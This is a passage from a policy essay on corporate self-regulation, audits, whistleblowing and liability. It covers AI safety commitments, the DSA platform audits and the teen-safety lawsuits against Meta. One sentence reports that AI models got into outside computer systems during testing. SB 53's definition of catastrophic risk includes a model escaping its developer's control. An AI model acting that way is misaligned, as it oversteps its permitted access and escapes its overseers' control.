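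Nobody can say exactly how much INPO contributed, because every operator joined and there were no non-members to compare. The NRC also tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island. King and Lenox suggest that INPO had an easier task than the chemical association, since it had fewer members and regulation limited competition between them. The limit on competition may matter less than it seems, because many reactors later passed to companies that sold electricity in competitive markets, and Hausman (2014) found no sign that safety got worse.

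Nuclear companies had strong commercial reasons to want safe plants, because a reactor that breaks down earns nothing and a meltdown can bankrupt its owner. INPO's record is encouraging for AI failures that would also be disastrous for the developer, such as the theft of a valuable model. It is less relevant to the endless feed, which earns more because it keeps teenagers awake.

### The White House commitments of 2023

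AI companies have made three major sets of joint promises. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, agreed to eight commitments at the White House. Another eight companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. Among other things, they promised to have staff and outsiders test models for dangers before release, to publish their models' capabilities and limitations, and to protect model weights, the learned numbers a thief would need to run a copy.

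The agreement included no inspections or penalties. The Federal Trade Commission can take action against companies that deceive consumers, so a flagrant breach of a public promise might have had legal consequences. But many promises were too vague for anyone to prove a breach.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, outside researchers Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) developed a detailed scoring scheme for the eight commitments and applied it to the 16 companies' disclosures. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, while the average was only a little over half. Companies did worst on the security of model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero.

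A company with a zero may still have protected its models, because the researchers could count only what it had made public, and some security measures work better if attackers do not know about them. But the public could not tell a company that kept this promise from one that ignored it, and King and Lenox expect free riding under that condition. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies disclose how they meet each commitment in a form that others can verify.

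### The Seoul commitments of 2024

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies from North America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. These commitments were more demanding on paper. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to define thresholds at which the risks from a model would be intolerable. If it could not keep the risks below those thresholds, it would not develop or deploy the model.

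A promise not to build a product is rare in any industry, but the commitments had no penalties, and each company could choose its own thresholds and change them later. The signatories also agreed to explain how, "if at all", outsiders such as governments and academics were involved in checking their conduct.

Most of the companies published something. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, counted 12 with published safety policies in 2025. Anyone can see whether a policy exists, so a company that missed the deadline risked at least some embarrassment. Judging whether a company follows its policy is much harder.

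When a dispute arose over the commitments signed in Seoul, nobody had the authority to settle it. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking them by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro in March without full safety information. That information followed weeks later, and Google said it was honouring the commitments. Anthropic also signed, and its decision to drop its unconditional promise to pause is hard to reconcile with the spirit of the agreement. But the agreement provides no way to decide whether that decision was a breach.

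### The White House accord of 2026

The latest promises followed a series of incidents in which AI models got into outside computer systems during testing. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon, which had signed the 2023 commitments, were not among them.

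The accord provides for four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models' capabilities and behaviour during training and use, and an internal team should check that this monitoring works. An independent external auditor or evaluator should assess the controls. An independent board committee should receive reports from the other three layers and make sure the company fixes any problems.

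At first there were no dates. On 3 December the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on deadlines, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out:

- **By 31 December 2026**, each company will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls.
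- **By 31 January 2027**, it will have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

The accord goes further on checking than the promises of 2023 and 2024, neither of which required a company to hire an auditor. Much will depend on who chooses and pays the auditors, and Stan notes that they have no deadline for finishing their work. Like the early Responsible Care codes, the accord calls for companies to set up procedures without specifying how much risk is acceptable, so a company could complete every step on time and still release a dangerous model.

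The accord has no formal sanctions. *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (Political Wire, 2026) quotes a description of it as "nonbinding". Trump called it "morally binding", and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that he praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing".

The task force's leaders have used stronger language, warning AI companies in October that they would not tolerate late notification of incidents or inadequate corrective action. But they did not discuss any new laws or rules at their first official meeting the same week, according to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026). They are also planning a system for companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and other problems. This could provide some of the surveillance that Short and Toffel found useful,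 though self-reporting by companies is weaker than inspection.

The six signatories could watch each other more easily than 180 chemical companies could, and they have agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. But they have not agreed to let their competitors' engineers inspect them, as nuclear operators did. Nuclear companies mostly did not compete for customers when INPO began, whereas an AI developer that opened its laboratory to a rival might give away its most valuable research. Antitrust law is another obstacle because, as King and Lenox note, it often limits how far members of an industry can punish each other for breaking a joint agreement.

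That leaves possible legislation as the main threat behind the accord, which states that turning the measures into laws or regulations may eventually make sense. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called the agreement only "a start", while the president's adviser David Sacks said that it showed the companies "accepting responsibility". The threat is credible only if companies expect a law to follow when they break their promises. But *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that on the day of the signing, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. By contrast, the NRC could already close nuclear operators' plants when the operators founded INPO.

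## Do outside audits, public disclosure and whistleblower protection change behaviour?

The White House accord requires AI companies to hire outside auditors, but an auditor can only tell people what a company is doing. Several more things have to happen before that knowledge changes a product. Suppose the short-video company's own tests show that its endless feed makes teenagers sleep less. An auditor or an employee has to find those results and report them honestly. The report has to reach someone who understands it and can cost the company money, such as a regulator, a court or a large advertiser. The company must then expect to lose more than the $3.2 million a year it gains by keeping the feed endless.

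Any of these steps can fail. An auditor who wants to be hired again may leave the results out, or the company may stop measuring sleep so there is nothing to find. A regulator may never read the report. If the harm is legal and customers don't mind it, the company can publish everything without changing what it does.

### An experiment with auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on auditors comes from factories. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran an experiment with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, reported in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Since 1996, Gujarat has required plants with a high potential to pollute to submit a yearly audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year to measure pollutants in its waste water and chimney gases. Bad readings could lead to a fine or closure,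 so plants had reason to prefer a lenient auditor.

Audit prices suggested that many auditors were not doing the work. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average for an audit, but the researchers estimated that collecting and analysing all the samples at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees.

The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants around Gujarat's two largest cities. The researchers randomly selected about half of them for a new system that lasted two years, while the rest went on hiring their own auditors. The new system had four parts:

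- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant could not choose another.
- A central fund paid auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, whatever they reported.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

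To measure accuracy, the researchers calculated a score for each pollutant:

Δ = (auditor's reading − engineers' reading) / σ,

where σ is the standard deviation of the engineers' readings. They then averaged the scores across pollutants. Zero meant that the auditor and the engineers agreed, and a negative score meant that the auditor had reported less pollution than the engineers found.

Towards the end, the engineers made surprise visits to plants under the old system. Auditors had reported 7% of these plants above the limit for particles in chimney gases, but the engineers found 59% above it. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the engineers' readings. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit.

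Under the new system, false reports of this kind fell by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more honestly when the plant did not choose and pay them, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system. The reduction was mostly in waste water and came almost entirely from the dirtiest plants. A few extreme readings account for part of it. When the researchers capped those readings, the estimate fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

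The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to how the regulator used its powers. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where a plant exceeded a limit more than tenfold, but in under 10% of cases where a plant was less than 50% over. Honest audits therefore reduced pollution mainly at plants the regulator was likely to act against.

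The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so they cannot say how much each part contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests that the bonuses helped. A higher fee alone would probably have achieved little, because an auditor could have kept the money and still invented the readings. Two years may also be too short to show whether plants learn to bribe the engineers who check the readings. The results convinced Gujarat's regulator to require random assignment of auditors in 2015, according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, an account by J-PAL, the research network behind many such experiments.

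The conflict of interest in Gujarat can arise wherever companies hire their own auditors. In 2013, Duflo and colleagues knew of no audit market in which someone other than the audited company hired the auditor. A technology company that picks its auditor can likewise look for one who will say little about its effects on teenagers' sleep, and auditors who want its business will know this.

The remedy would be harder to copy. Gujarat had a numerical limit for each pollutant, a standard way to repeat a measurement, and a regulator that could cut off a plant's electricity. No such limit exists for lost sleep, and understanding a recommendation algorithm takes longer than sampling waste water. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning an auditor to a complicated client for more than a year.

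### New York's audits of hiring software

New York City requires bias audits of hiring software but sets no limit on how much bias they may find. Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, applies to employers that use software to score or rank candidates for jobs and promotions. Every year the employer must hire an independent auditor to check whether the software favours people of a particular sex or race. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that it uses the software.

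The auditor calculates an "impact ratio", which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. If the software selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 30/40, or 0.75. By a rule of thumb in US employment law, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of possible discrimination. But an employer could publish a ratio of 0.75, or even 0.4, and still comply with Local Law 144, though it might be breaking other laws. The city relied on publicity to let applicants avoid biased employers and to give employers a reason to buy fairer software.

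*Null Compliance* (2024) tested whether applicants could find employers' audit reports and notices. In autumn 2023, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each. The study counted 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York, 14 had published an audit.

The others may not all have broken the law, because employers largely decide for themselves whether it covers them. Under the city's rules, the law applies only if the employer relies solely on the software's output, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Two employers could use identical software, and one could avoid an audit by saying that its recruiters gave the score less weight. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

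An outsider who finds no audit therefore cannot tell whether the employer has no such software, considers itself exempt or is breaking the law. The researchers call this "null compliance". Their sample came mostly from employers that recruit Cornell University students, so the figures might differ for warehouses or restaurants.

The published audits may have been too reassuring. Only nine of their 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, but in interviews for a companion study, people in the audit industry said that many of the tools on the market, and possibly most, fell below that level. Several audit firms also had clients that paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One employer took down a report with ratios below 0.8, though it may have done so because it had stopped using the software in New York.

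Employers have a financial reason not to publish a bad audit result. The fine is at most $1,500 a day for each violation, or $547,500 for a violation that lasts all year, while published evidence of bias could help applicants win a much larger sum in a lawsuit. If employers act on this, most published audits will be favourable.

For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) had collected 116 published audits by early November 2024, and they too describe great difficulty in finding them. The city keeps no central collection, so even a regulator comparing employers would have to search their websites.

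The city enforces the law mainly in response to complaints, but applicants seldom know enough to complain. In December 2025 New York's State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, judged this enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings. The city agency responsible for the law had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The staff also made test calls to the city's complaint line, and 75% never reached the agency. The agency has since agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

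Local Law 144 did change some behaviour. *Null Compliance* reports that one employer said it used automated hiring software elsewhere but had chosen not to use it for jobs in New York. It is unclear whether this made its hiring fairer, because the law doesn't require audits of human recruiters. Nobody has shown that the law reduced discrimination, and it would be very hard to find out because so few employers publish their audit results.

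### Europe's audits of the largest platforms

The European Union's Digital Services Act is clearer about whom it covers. The European Commission designates the online platforms and search engines that reach about a tenth of the EU's population each month. In August 2026 it designated ChatGPT as a search engine (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*).

Each designated company must assess the risks of its service every year, including risks to children and to users' physical and mental well-being. It must act to reduce those risks, pay an independent auditor to check whether it complies with the law, and publish the results. The Commission can fine a company that does not comply. If the short-video company were large enough, it would have to assess how its feed affects teenagers, and its auditor would have to judge whether it had done so properly.

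Nineteen companies published their first reports on systemic risks under the Digital Services Act in late 2024. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Systemic Risk Assessment under the Digital Services Act* (2025) welcomed them as an important step, since major platforms had never before had to assess and report such risks. But it also found that most of the reports gave too little attention to how a platform's design contributes to the risks and were vague about the data and methods behind their conclusions.

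Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, read most of the audits and found that the auditors had avoided the hardest questions. The accounting firm Ernst & Young (EY) audited YouTube and expressly gave no opinion on the "design, operation, and monitoring" of its algorithms. EY did check that the main factors in YouTube's recommendation code matched those YouTube had publicly disclosed. That check could reveal a false statement, but not whether the recommendations keep people awake. KPMG and Deloitte included similar disclaimers in their audits of TikTok and LinkedIn.

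Companies also helped define compliance. Where the law requires platforms to act "promptly", EY's audit of Facebook used the definition from Facebook's management. Under its contract with Meta, EY would not provide legal interpretations. Holznagel argues that an auditor who works this way checks whether a company follows its own reading of the law.

An audit can miss an obvious weakness. The EU's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to offer a feed that does not rely on a profile of the user. Campaign groups complained that Facebook and Instagram did not remember the choice and kept returning users to the personalised feed. EY, which audited Meta's compliance, did not mention this as a problem.

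EY and KPMG also gave no conclusion on several of Facebook's and TikTok's duties, including the protection of children, because the Commission was already investigating compliance with them. The auditors said the investigations might produce evidence they had not seen. Holznagel finds nothing in the act that allows auditors to withhold a conclusion for this reason. The audits were therefore least informative on the subjects where the Commission already suspected a breach.

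Other researchers report similar weaknesses. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) examined four of the first audits and found that auditors took inconsistent approaches and used no advanced methods to test algorithms. Zornetta (2026), in *Beyond Self-Reporting*, studied the audits of all 19 companies and found serious problems in how auditors verified the figures that platforms publish about themselves.

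X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, was more critical. It examined X's risk assessments even though the Commission was investigating them, and wrote that it had seen no evidence that X had conducted them in a "robust and effective way". X then replaced FTI with BDO (Albert, 2025, *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*). X may have had other reasons for the change. But it was free to replace a critical auditor, as the plants in Gujarat were not during the experiment, and other audit firms will have noticed what happened to FTI.

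Auditors do report some failures by the companies that pay them. According to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*, every audit in the first round except Wikipedia's contained negative conclusions. In the second round, in 2025, 19 platforms received negative opinions and two received positive ones. Failing one of many duties is enough for a negative opinion, so these figures are less severe than they look. They also don't show whether auditors are as frank about an expensive flaw in the main product as about a missing form.

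The reports have also revealed useful details. Facebook, for example, considers that a user "frequently" posts illegal content after seven violations in a year, and then blocks the user's content in the country concerned for 24 hours. Holznagel finds this surprisingly lenient. Because the threshold is now public, parents, campaigners and regulators can argue about a specific number rather than a general promise.

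Later rounds of risk assessments have brought only modest improvement. EDRi's *Five lessons from three years of risk assessments* (2026), by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, reviewed three years of reports from Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and X. It found some progress, but the companies often gave no evidence for their claims about risks and their measures against them. Arning, in *Latest DSA Risk Assessment Reports Are 'Copy & Paste'*, found no relevant progress between the first and second sets of reports on risks to democratic debate.

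Even regulators have made limited use of the material. A board of European regulators publishes a yearly overview of the main risks, but *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (2026) criticises the first overview for mostly describing what companies had submitted, without clearly linking claims to sources. As another round of reports came out, Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, introduced a searchable library that people can question through an AI assistant. The library should make companies much easier to compare, though it cannot recover test results that companies left out.

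Most of this criticism comes from academics and campaign groups who judged the documents. That lets them identify gaps in a report but not see whether a company quietly fixed a problem before its auditor arrived. No one has yet compared similar platforms with and without such audits, as Duflo and colleagues did with factories.

### What employees reveal

An employee may know about a test result that the company did not disclose. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former product manager at Facebook, gave thousands of internal documents to *The Wall Street Journal* and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets. The documents included research on how Instagram affected teenage girls. Two weeks after the *Journal* began publishing its articles, Instagram paused work on a version for children under 13, though Adam Mosseri, head of Instagram, still defended the project.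 Facebook already had the research, so the most likely reason for the pause is that parents and legislators could now read about it.

Exposure can also make a company less willing to learn about harm. In September 2025 *The Washington Post* reported allegations by current and former Meta employees that, after Haugen's disclosures, the company's lawyers had restricted research into children's safety in virtual reality. Meta denied suppressing research. *Null Compliance* describes a similar incentive for employers in New York, who can avoid damaging evidence about their hiring software by never commissioning an audit. Requiring companies to disclose test results works much better when they must also carry out the tests.

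The broadest evidence on whistleblowers concerns financial fraud. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Of the frauds the companies did not reveal themselves, employees exposed about 17%, compared with 7% for the SEC and 10% for auditors, who had a professional duty to examine the accounts.

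In 82% of the cases with a named employee whistleblower, the employee reported being fired, quitting under pressure or losing important responsibilities as a result. Legal protection can help someone win back a job or get compensation, but it can't make other companies want to hire them.

Money may help to make up for what whistleblowers lose by speaking out. Under the US False Claims Act, a person who exposes fraud against the government can sue on its behalf and usually keep between 15% and 30% of the money recovered. These rewards are often available in health care, where the government is a major customer. Dyck and his co-authors found that employees revealed 41% of the frauds in health care, compared with 14% in other industries. Health care differs from other industries in many ways, so rewards may not explain the whole gap.

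Rewards for whistleblowers also seem to deter fraud. The 2010 Dodd-Frank Act introduced payments to whistleblowers of 10% to 30% of the penalties in large cases brought by the SEC. Some companies had already faced similar rewards under state laws, so the act changed less for them. Berger and Lee (2022), in *Did the Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?*, used those companies as a comparison group. They estimate that the new rewards reduced the likelihood of accounting fraud by roughly 12% to 22% at newly exposed companies.

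*Can Whistleblowers Root Out Public Expenditure Fraud?* (Leder-Luis, 2023) examines whistleblower cases about Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people. Cases that produced settlements of $1.9 billion saved Medicare almost $19 billion, mainly because other providers stopped making similar claims. So one employee's disclosure can change behaviour well beyond their own company.

These studies concern conduct that was already illegal and for which a court could set a financial penalty. An SEC reward is a share of the penalty, so a whistleblower who reported the endless feed would receive nothing if the feed breaks no law.

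### Which disclosures does the law protect?

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, protects employees who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents at companies that develop the most powerful AI models. They may report a concern to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to investigate or correct the problem. The company may not punish them for this or use a contract to prevent it. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates on each report to the person who made it.

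The employee needs reasonable cause to believe either that the company has violated SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a "catastrophic risk". This term covers only certain dangers, such as a model that helps someone make a biological weapon or escapes its developer's control, and only if they could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property in a single incident.

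SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, so some broken promises now violate the law. An employee who learns that the company is ignoring its framework can therefore report this with legal protection. The voluntary commitments made in Seoul in 2024 had nothing comparable. A company can still rewrite its framework if it publishes the new version and gives its reasons.

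European law protects a wider range of people. The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 covers contractors, job applicants and former staff as well as employees, and since August 2026 it has applied to breaches of the EU's AI Act. People can report inside the company or go straight to the authorities. The directive also protects people who go public if they have good reason to fear an imminent danger to the public, or if the authorities fail to act in time. But the report must concern a breach of EU law in one of the areas the directive covers, such as product safety, consumer protection or data privacy. A breach can include conduct that obeys the wording of a rule but defeats its purpose.

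US federal law protects people who report particular offences, such as securities fraud, but has no general protection for people who report AI safety concerns. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which senators from both parties introduced in May 2025, would protect employees and contractors who report violations of federal law connected with AI, or security lapses that could let someone steal advanced AI technology. It would also protect those who report a company's failure to respond to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security, even if the company had broken no law.

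Suppose an engineer at the short-video company wants to reveal the sleep study. SB 53 would not help, since its definition of catastrophic risk does not cover lost sleep and the company may not develop advanced models. The European directive would help if, for instance, the feed broke a consumer protection rule. Under the federal bill, the engineer could argue that the feed endangers public health, but a court might not consider the danger substantial and specific enough. None of these measures offers a reward.

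The engineer would be in a stronger position if the company had lied about the study. Haugen's complaints to the SEC, for example, alleged that Facebook had misled its investors about what it knew. Companies may not deceive investors, even about harmful products they can legally sell. Disclosure laws can therefore extend what a whistleblower may safely report. If the law required the company to publish what it knew about teenagers' sleep, hiding the study would be an offence even if the endless feed remained legal.

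In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies, most of them from OpenAI, published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that ordinary whistleblower protection focuses on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet covered by any law. They asked companies to let staff raise such concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent expert body, and to accept public warnings if no adequate channel existed.

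A few weeks earlier, *Vox* had reported that OpenAI required departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise the company, or risk losing shares they had already earned. After the report, OpenAI released former employees from those terms, but they still had to keep its confidential information secret, which could include the evidence for their warnings.

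## Do fines, liability and approval rules change what teams are told to build?

The short-video company could publish its sleep study and still keep the endless feed, as long as the feed remained legal and profitable. Courts can make the feed less profitable by ordering the company to compensate people it has harmed. Regulators can fine the company, forbid endless feeds, or require it to prove that a feed is safe before launching it.

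### Paying for harm afterwards, or preventing it beforehand

Under liability, the company decides what to launch and pays if someone it has harmed wins in court. Under a safety rule or an approval system, officials decide what the company may launch, even if nobody has been hurt yet. Shavell (1984) argues in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* that the better choice depends on who knows most about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, how likely it is to be sued, and what each system costs to run.

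A company usually understands its product better than a regulator does. If it expects to pay for harm, it has a reason to use that knowledge to find the cheapest way to prevent that harm. A poorly informed regulator might ban a harmless feature or require a useless safeguard. But a regulator may know more when the evidence is spread across many companies, or when no company has a reason to do the research.

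Liability works badly when the harm could exceed what the company owns. A start-up with $10 million in assets loses the same $10 million whether it causes $20 million of damage or $2 billion, so it has no extra financial reason to prevent the larger disaster. It also works badly when victims don't know what harmed them, can't prove it, or have each lost too little to hire a lawyer. One advantage of liability is that courts mostly cost money only after something has gone wrong, while a regulator has to supervise careful companies too.

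Liability makes a company bear a share qm of the harm it causes, where q is the share of harm for which victims win compensation and m is the damages they win as a multiple of that harm. If victims win compensation for 5% of the harm and receive exactly what they lost, the company bears 5% of the total. In the earlier example, the video company preferred the pausing feed once it bore 20%, so with q still at 5%, damages would have to be four times the compensated harm to change its decision.

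Shavell's companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1984), finds that using both is generally best. A rule can set a minimum for everyone, and liability then gives companies with unusually dangerous products a reason to do more.

On this reasoning, the case for prior rules is strongest for an AI model that could help someone kill thousands of people, because no developer could pay the damages. The video company could afford to pay for lost sleep, but a teenager would struggle to prove that the feed, rather than homework or anxiety, caused the harm. In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act also protects platforms from most claims over what their users post, so recent lawsuits have focused on how companies designed their apps.

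### A reward scheme that Europe stopped

The EU used its Digital Services Act to get TikTok to withdraw a feature meant to keep people watching. The feature was part of TikTok Lite, a separate version of the app launched in France and Spain in April 2024, and it gave users points for watching videos, liking posts, following creators and inviting friends (EUbusiness, *Tiktok accedes to EU demand to withdraw Lite Rewards*).

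The act requires a very large platform to assess the risks of such a feature before launching it, and TikTok had not done so. On 22 April the European Commission opened formal proceedings, and TikTok suspended the scheme almost immediately. TikTok then promised to withdraw the scheme from the EU permanently and not to replace it with something similar, and on 5 August the Commission made that promise binding. Breaking it could lead to fines, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *TikTok to permanently withdraw TikTok Lite rewards programme from the EU* (2024). The case took 105 days, and TikTok did not concede that it had broken the law.

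This was a real product change, but TikTok probably gave up little by making it. The scheme was a few weeks old, ran in two countries and was not essential to TikTok's business. The breach was also easy to prove, because the missing risk assessment was a breach in itself and the Commission did not have to show that the points had harmed anyone.

Cases about the main product have moved much more slowly. The Commission took almost two years to reach a preliminary finding, in February 2026, that TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and personalised recommendations broke the act. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) concludes that TikTok had not properly assessed how these features could harm users, including children. The law firm Schjødt's analysis, *Addictive platform design under DSA scrutiny*, notes that the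 Commission wants TikTok to redesign its core features instead of relying on opt-in controls. Meta's experience with optional break reminders, which almost no teenagers used, suggests the Commission is right.

TikTok called the findings "categorically false" and said it would contest them (Daher, 2026, *TikTok to challenge “categorically false” DSA addictive design findings*). In July 2026 the Commission reached a similar preliminary finding about Instagram and Facebook. If it confirms its findings, it can fine each company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. So far the act has quickly stopped a new feature that was peripheral to TikTok's business, but TikTok still has the endless feed its business depends on after more than two years of investigation.

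### Britain's Children's Code

The UK's Children's Code seems to have changed more products with fewer formal cases. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces British data protection law, gave companies until September 2021 to comply. The code covers online services that children are likely to use, including services meant for adults. Under the code, companies should put children's interests first, give children high-privacy settings by default, and avoid designs that nudge them into weakening those settings.

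Several large companies changed their products in the months before the British deadline. YouTube turned off autoplay by default for users aged 13 to 17 and switched on break and bedtime reminders. TikTok stopped sending push notifications to younger teenagers after 9 p.m. and to 16- and 17-year-olds after 10 p.m. Instagram announced its compromise on private accounts for new users under 16 that July, so the deadline may be another reason Meta accepted part of a proposal it had turned down the year before.

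*Impact of regulation on children's digital lives* (Wood, 2024), published by a research centre at the London School of Economics, counted 128 announced changes to children's safety and privacy at Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap between 2017 and 2024. The number peaked at 42 in 2021, which is when a peak would be expected if the code had prompted the changes. The count is useful because it records what companies did to their products, while most research on ethics in companies records what people say about their work.

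However, Frances Haugen's disclosures also came in 2021, and other governments were preparing their own laws. The count treats a small new menu the same as the end of autoplay, and it relies on company announcements. Steve Wood had been a deputy commissioner at the office that wrote the code, so he had some reason to want it to succeed. The count also doesn't show whether children slept better. Many of them would not have received the new settings at all, because they were registered as adults. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, found in 2022 that this was true of about a third of children aged 8 to 17 with a social media profile.

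Even so, the code avoided two problems that limit court cases. Nobody had to prove that autoplay had injured a particular child, and YouTube and TikTok faced the same requirements at the same time.

### What American courts have ordered

In the United States, most of the pressure has come from lawsuits. These are the main results of the 2026 cases against Meta over harm to young users:

| Case | Result | Money | Design changes | Status |
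|---|---|---|---|---|
| A young woman, K.G.M., against Meta and Google, Los Angeles | Jury found both liable | $6 million | None ordered | Judge upheld the verdict in June; Meta appealed |
| New Mexico against Meta | Jury verdict in March, judge's order in August | $375 million, then $567 million | Monthly time limit for under-18s, hidden like counts, warnings | Meta said it would appeal |
| 48 states, Washington, D.C., and several territories against Meta | Settlement in August | Up to about $18 billion over ten years | Daily time limit and night-time block by default | Announced subject to court approval |

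The Los Angeles award was tiny for companies of this size, but the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) pointed out that it set a precedent and could influence design choices. K.G.M.'s case was a "bellwether", a test case that helps both sides estimate what similar claims are worth. California courts have grouped more than 3,000 of these claims, and federal courts more than 3,000 others. If 6,000 plaintiffs each won $6 million, the total would be $36 billion. Most would win less or nothing, but a company can't ignore the possibility of a loss that large.

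In New Mexico, Judge Bryan Biedscheid compared the psychological harm to children from Meta's apps to pollution from factories. *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* (Huamani and Schuettler, 2026) reports that his order includes a limit of 90 hours a month for users under 18 and requires Meta to hide like counts on minors' accounts unless a parent decides otherwise. The order sets no deadline for these changes.

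Biedscheid did not restrict autoplay, infinite scroll or algorithmic recommendations, reasoning that the whole industry uses them and that restricting only Meta would put it at a disadvantage to its competitors. Under this reasoning, the more widely companies use a harmful design, the harder it becomes for a court to stop any one of them. A legislature or regulator can avoid this problem by restricting every company at once.

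### The settlement that depends on TikTok and YouTube

The agreement between Meta and the states addresses the same problem by contract. Meta settled eight days into the Oakland trial, before Mark Zuckerberg was due to testify. Fortune (2026) reported that the states had argued for penalties that could reach hundreds of billions of dollars. Meta denied wrongdoing.

The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists the main changes for users under 18. A two-hour daily limit and a block between midnight and 6 a.m. will apply by default, and only a parent can lift them. Meta will hide like counts and ban filters that imitate cosmetic surgery. An independent auditor will check compliance and may take concerns directly to the attorneys general.

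Years earlier, Meta's leaders had rejected proposals to hide like counts and permanently ban filters that mimic cosmetic surgery, though some of the company's staff supported them. The proposals were much the same in 2026, but rejecting them had become far more expensive.

The agreement is weaker on the features that keep people scrolling. Meta (2026) says teenagers will be able to turn off autoplay and choose a feed that is not personalised. Both are optional, and few teenagers are likely to use them unless parents insist. Messaging is exempt from the time limits. In the Harvard Gazette's *Will Meta settlement reduce physical, mental health risks for young users?* (2026), a scholar warned that a determined teenager could get around the restrictions. Arturo Béjar, the former Meta engineering director, objected that the agreement lets Meta define harm, so teenagers may spend less time in the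 app but see the same material. He told Ortutay, Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Meta reaches landmark $18 billion settlement with states*, that two hours of alcohol or cigarettes a day would still be bad for a child.

Meta must pay about 30% of the money, or $5.3 billion, only if YouTube and TikTok introduce a one-hour daily limit, a night-time block and age checks, and make large payments themselves. If they do, Meta's limit falls to one hour per app and its night-time block lengthens to nine hours. Meta argues that teenagers who reach a limit on one app move to another.

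That argument is sound but limited, and it also serves Meta's interests. Platformer describes the arrangement as a prisoner's dilemma that Meta is presenting as moral leadership, and argues that Congress should decide such questions. Tech Brew's *The $1 trillion Meta trial that wasn’t* suggests that Meta escaped a drastic redesign and may have gained an advantage over its rivals. Google and TikTok must now either pay and change their products or risk lawsuits from the same states.

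Other companies have also chosen to settle. In May, Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap settled with a Kentucky school district whose claim was meant to be a test case for about 1,200 others. In September, TikTok agreed to pay Alabama at least $100 million. In the autumn, all four companies settled with two teenagers from Mississippi and Illinois on confidential terms. Snap did so on the day opening statements were due.

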